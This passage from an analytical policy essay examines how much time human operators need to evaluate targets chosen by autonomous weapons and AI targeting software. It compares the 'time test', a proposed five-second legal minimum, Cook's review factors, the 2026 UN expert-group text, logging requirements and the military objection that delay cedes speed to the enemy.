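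The analogy is weak because an operator who has five seconds and sees the label "rocket launcher" may reasonably believe it, especially if the labels have usually been right. The operator may then be blameless even though nobody has evaluated the vehicle. For the time test, the better question is whether commanders and designers were reasonable to allow only five seconds.

Sari argues that it would be better to leave the December draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" open than to adopt a poor definition, which could mislead the states that later have to work out the details. That is sensible advice for treaty drafters, but an engineer who has to set the length of a countdown still needs a number.

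### The idealized operator

Heller's main objection is that standards of human control rely on an idealized human who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with this ideal, that Sharkey's conditions require an operator who meets it, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists.

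One study he cites is a particular problem for the time test because its participants had much longer than a few seconds and still did not judge carefully. Naval air-defence officers monitored incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each and judged how threatening the aircraft were. They could use radar emissions, airline schedules, intercepted conversations, replies to radio warnings, and changes in height and speed. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

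Heller concludes that human control during an attack makes matters worse, and that training can do little about it. He prefers what Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting, when they can reason slowly and consult others, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers.

This argument shares a good deal with the time test. Heller trusts the people who certify a weapon largely because they are not in a hurry. He and Sharkey agree that hurried people judge badly, but Sharkey would slow the attack down, while Heller would remove the hurried person from it. Heller could accept that a weapon is effectively autonomous when its operator has 20 seconds to evaluate a target and needs 50, but deny that this is a reason to object to the weapon.

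His objection is stronger against the idea of a competent operator, which the time test uses to define the required time. If that operator never tires and always weighs the sources correctly, the estimate will be too short for real crews, so trials would have to include people at the end of a long watch.

The case for certification also has gaps. Heller cites research describing overtrust in machines as "perhaps even intractable", but the West Point cadets in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's experiment rejected most of the wrong advice they could check themselves. Calm staff can certify that a munition recognises tanks, but not that a family will stay out of the valley after launch. Heller also expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than soldiers do. If he is right, as he may be, that would be a strong argument for using them, but it would not change their classification.

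### What each test is good for

An intervention-based definition suits design reviews because engineers can establish whether a weapon can fire without a human command. Reviewers must then assess the quality of the remaining human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Reviewers can examine the override in the design and measure the performance in trials. To apply the time test, they must estimate how much time operators will have to evaluate targets in the weapon's expected roles.

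The time test is much more useful for judging a particular attack, because investigators no longer have to guess at the circumstances. If the officer had 20 seconds to evaluate the target and needed 40 minutes, investigators should question whoever set the pace. If the officer had an hour, they should turn to questions of meaningful human control and find out what evidence the officer could see and whether a refusal would have stopped the attack. They can learn almost nothing about how carefully anyone considered the target from the fact that someone pressed "approve".

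A treaty's scope has to be more stable than the time test would make it. The same weapon could fall under the treaty one day and outside it the next, and usually only the attacking state would have the records to show which. Meaningful human control would also be a poor boundary, since governments could avoid the treaty by claiming that their control was meaningful. It works better as a duty that applies to weapons already within the scope. States can apply an intervention-based definition to a weapon before anyone has used it, which is a good reason to prefer that definition for setting the scope.

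The drawback of such a treaty is that it leaves out most targeting software. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the agenda of the Geneva talks "very narrow" for this reason, according to Arab News' *‘A moral red line’*. In September, American and Russian diplomats also removed a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post.

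Some limits, such as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, can reduce the need for hurried judgments without anybody timing an operator. A tank usually takes less time to evaluate than a bus that may be carrying troops. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore this restriction. But it would apply only to weapons within the treaty's scope, so it would not help the officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name.

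## Writing decision time into law and policy

A government can protect an operator's time to decide without first settling which weapons are autonomous. It can set a minimum decision time in seconds, make time one of several factors in weapons reviews, or require armed forces to limit the pace of attacks to what their operators can handle. Each approach has been proposed, but "time" does not mean the same thing in all the proposals.

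### The five-second minimum

The most specific proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. In *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026, ARI asked Congress to require a "5-second minimum human decision window before autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

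In ARI's companion article *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik words the rule differently, requiring five seconds to pass between the machine's recommendation and the attack. Neither version specifies what happens if the operator does nothing in that time. If the weapon then fires, the operator has only five seconds to veto the attack, and an operator who looks away has still complied with the law. If the weapon holds its fire, the five seconds only determine when the operator can first approve the attack. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests that the weapon should hold its fire, but a statute would have to make this explicit.

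ARI bases the five-second figure mainly on two kinds of research. In studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, those with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of their situation. Drivers' understanding improved with more time, but only slowly after about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, in which soldiers identified others less well when the position data they received were about ten seconds old.

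The driving studies are relevant to how quickly people take in a scene, but a driver only has to work out where the other cars are and where they are going. A weapon's operator must also judge whether a vehicle is a lawful target and whether destroying it would justify the likely deaths nearby. The upper limit is less convincing because it concerns the age of the data rather than how long anyone thought about them. An operator who has watched a live picture for ten seconds still has current data. The research does show that the picture must stay live during any compulsory wait. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 75 metres in five seconds, which could take it from an empty road into a market.

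ARI also cites the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. It says the crew had less than ten seconds, while the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry gives about a minute. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, but by that reasoning the five-second minimum it proposes is also too short. Viteznik concedes that the minimum would not have solved the problem in the Tornado case, but thinks it could make a solution possible. ARI calls time necessary but insufficient, and also wants better training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question recommendations.

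### What an operator can do in five seconds

Five seconds is enough for all three evaluations only if people have done almost all the work beforehand. An operator who has watched an enemy warship for an hour may need only five seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. But evaluating the missile over open sea required nine seconds in the earlier example, and evaluating the vehicle in the town required 50, even after preparation. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names took four times the proposed minimum. At five seconds per target, one officer could approve 720 targets an hour.

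The minimum therefore mainly guards against reflex and accident. ARI's account of the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, which relies on a study by John Hawley, shows why this could still be useful. The tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" status as preparation, and either did not know or forgot that the system would then fire automatically. If the screen had shown a clear warning and the system had waited five seconds, someone might have cancelled the launch.

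Viteznik stresses that commanders could require more decision time where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal. An armed force could test its crews and then require, for example, five seconds for a warship far out at sea, two minutes for a vehicle in a town and an hour for a person whom software has identified from phone records. Without these longer requirements, designers would have little reason to give operators more than the legal minimum of five seconds.

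### Exemptions for defensive systems

Viteznik's clearest examples of exempt systems are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Systems that intercept mortar rounds and artillery shells would also be exempt. All of these systems target projectiles in flight, whereas the five-second minimum would normally apply to attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles.

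An exemption for projectiles is easier to apply than one for defence in general, because a system's owner could describe attacks as defence too. Cook imagines a system that detects an artillery launch and fires at the launcher in enemy territory, not at the shell. It might even fire before a launch that it classifies as "imminent", or attack any weapon that enters a contested part of the South China Sea.

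Even the narrower exemption has a serious gap, because it depends on identifying the projectile correctly. The Patriot crews in 2003 and the crew of the USS Gettysburg in 2024 thought they were firing at missiles. Viteznik's list of exclusions includes "other inbound intercepts", so the five-second rule would presumably not have applied to the Patriot shootdowns that ARI uses to argue for it. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting the exemption to objects that are very unlikely to be aircraft, such as a rocket-propelled grenade a few metres from a tank. That limit would exclude an object descending at the speed of a Tornado jet.

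### Time, geography and discernment

Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would have reviewers assess three factors when deciding whether a weapon is under meaningful human control:

- **Time:** how long the weapon could go on to strike after people lose the ability to abort or divert the attack.
- **Geography:** how large an area the weapon could strike in, and what is there.
- **Discernment:** how well the weapon distinguishes its target and judges the circumstances before striking.

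Reviewers would consider the factors together, so a weapon that did badly on one or two would have to do well on the rest. Cook applies the test to an anti-personnel mine, the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile and ACTUV, a planned uncrewed vessel for hunting submarines.

| | Mine | AMRAAM | ACTUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without control | Practically unlimited | A few minutes | Up to 90 days |
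| Area | A few feet for each mine, but minefields can be large | Within about 100 km of the launch, high in the air | Possibly huge stretches of ocean |
| Discernment | Anything heavy enough sets it off | Tracks the designated target | Unknown, but presumably limited to enemy submarines |
| Cook's assessment | Likely to fail unless civilians are absent | Scores much higher than the mine | Between the other two |

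Cook suggests that ACTUV would do better if it had to check in with an operator regularly or patrol a smaller area.

Cook's time factor is almost the opposite of the time test, because it favors a short period after people lose control, whereas the test requires a long enough period before they have to decide. A ship's gun that fires six seconds after showing its operator a target does well on Cook's factor because the engagement is over almost immediately. Cook agrees with Human Rights Watch in a footnote that a supervised weapon is in practice fully autonomous if it is too fast for anyone to intervene, but his three factors do not identify such weapons.

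Reviewers could add the operator's decision time as a fourth factor, but they would need to be careful about letting the software's discernment make up for too little time. Doing so is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea. It makes less sense when the operator is there to catch the software's mistakes, because reviewers would then be relying on the judgments the operator is supposed to check.

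Cook admits that governments could exploit the test's grey areas and that sanctions would be hard to sustain. He replies that lawyers already work with similar balancing tests, such as proportionality. That is a fair answer for a review inside one government, but it would not help another government prove the review wrong.

### Keeping speed and scale within human capacities

In its June 2026 briefing on military AI, Human Rights Watch joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign in asking states to keep all military systems under meaningful human control, which includes keeping their speed and scale within the "cognitive capacities of users". The demand covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but sets no minimum decision time in seconds.

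The word "scale" can cover cases that the five-second minimum misses. An officer who spends five seconds on each target meets the minimum every time, but can approve 720 targets an hour, which is almost certainly more than anyone can evaluate.

To apply the standard, an army would have to measure how accurately its reviewers evaluate targets at different speeds. Suppose that in trials, reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong targets planted as a test when they check four targets an hour, but only five out of ten when they check twelve. A commander could then limit each reviewer to four an hour and either add staff or attack fewer targets. This limit would suit the task in a way that no single figure in a statute could. The weakness is that the army would run the trials itself and decide how many missed errors to accept.

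### What the United Nations text requires

In September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted a report that requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. According to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, the report also specifies how people exercise both and lists related measures.

A statement from the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), lists the main measures in the draft at that point:

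- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful;
- limits on the scale of operation, types of target, time, area and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

In this list, "time" means how long the weapon may operate, not how long a person has to decide. The ICRC told delegates that the measures set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. Neither the chair's summary of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's account of it mentions a duty to give operators time to evaluate a target.

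Decision time came up in the debate as a reason for requiring less of operators. One proposed phrase would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a human probably could not intervene meaningfully. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older "human judgment and control", which it said might imply continuous human supervision. The ICRC argued that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

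Türkiye objected to constant direct control in a statement on the last day, according to another United Nations transcript. It also insisted that the text creates no new legal standard and does not oblige states to share source code or training data. Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other states, but it shows how hard it would be to use the text against a state whose operators approve targets too quickly.

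The final text left out some of the provisions most useful for regulating decision time. Human Rights Watch reports that it dropped references to explainability and traceability. Traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct what an operator saw and did. The text also dropped references to design and development, the stages when engineers decide how long a countdown lasts. A day before the end of the talks, the chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

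### Two more years

The November review conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate but left the legal force of any instrument undecided, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

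The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. The group could still add a rule on decision time to the text, but it works by consensus, and Russia said in September that states should choose their own forms of human control. A fixed number of seconds therefore seems more likely to appear first in national law or military doctrine.

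### What logs would have to record

Viteznik imagines a naval intelligence officer whose screen shows a boat, a recommendation to attack it and a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer has time to read the score, but not to check whether an intercepted signal really came from that boat. The officer authorises the attack, and the system's log shows only that a human approved it.

To apply the time test, investigators would need a much fuller record:

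1. when the system first displayed the target, and the last moment at which the operator could have changed the outcome;
2. what the screen showed, and which other evidence the operator opened;
3. when the operator approved, refused or tried to stop the attack;
4. how many other targets were waiting, and who had set the pace or the countdown;
5. what people had checked beforehand, and when.

This record would show how much time the operator had and how much they used, but it could not directly show how much they needed. To estimate that, inspectors could replay the case to other trained crews without a deadline.

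The operator's own commanders could inspect the logs most quickly, but they may have set the pace of the attacks. A military inspector general would be more independent, and a legislature could give a few of its members and staff access to secret records. Foreign governments and the families of people killed would rarely see anything, because armed forces keep targeting records secret and companies protect their software. Human Rights Watch calls for audits, reviews after attacks and accessible ways for victims to seek redress. Under ARI's proposal, Congress would hear about waivers, but because the proposal does not require logs, it would not learn whether operators had received their five seconds in ordinary attacks.

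### Waiting without looking

A fixed minimum decision time is easy to verify, but an operator can easily meet it without evaluating the target. If engineers disabled the "approve" button for five seconds, the operator could just wait for it to become active, and the log would still record full compliance. Several countdowns could also run at once, as with the dozen weapons in the earlier example, so a well-drafted statute would forbid overlapping decision periods for the same operator.

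Inspectors could look for approvals that come just after the fifth second, for easy and difficult targets alike. This pattern would suggest that operators were waiting for the button rather than evaluating the target. But operators who knew about the check could open a file without reading it and approve after nine seconds. Planted false targets are harder to get around, because the operator has to notice that something is wrong. The system would have to block any attack on them.

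### Delay against a faster enemy

Armed forces have a serious objection to requiring decision time. Cook quotes the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who argue that future combat may be too fast for human operators, so a force without fully autonomous weapons would lose the initiative. Suppose two tanks detect each other at the same moment, each can fire after two seconds, and a shell takes another two seconds to arrive. A crew that has to wait five seconds will be hit before it can fire. Viteznik accepts that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed.

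The minimum adds less delay than it may seem to, however, because it only affects operators who would otherwise have approved sooner. An operator who normally takes seven seconds is not delayed, and one who takes two is delayed by three. Viteznik adds that American systems already have to cope with delays in receiving data, and that Aegis and Patriot supervisors have a few seconds to intervene. ARI also quotes Scharre's point that homing missiles already steer themselves, so a human only has to authorise the target, which need not take long.

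Speed can also be dangerous for the side that has it. Cook gives the example of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators disagreed about the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. If two armies' weapons reacted to each other that quickly, they might escalate a fight before either commander understood what had started it.

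None of these replies helps the crew in the tank duel, so a waiver for such cases is reasonable. It should cover a particular kind of target in a particular area and then expire, because a standing waiver for a whole war would largely undo the rule. If an enemy jams the link between a weapon and its operator, however, a longer decision window does not help, and the only human evaluation is whatever people did before launch.

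The objection is much weaker for most of the targets on an AI system's list. An analyst can spend an hour checking a target such as a warehouse without the risk that it will fire first. A large army mainly needs enough staff to give every target that hour, and a five-second minimum would not make the army assign them.
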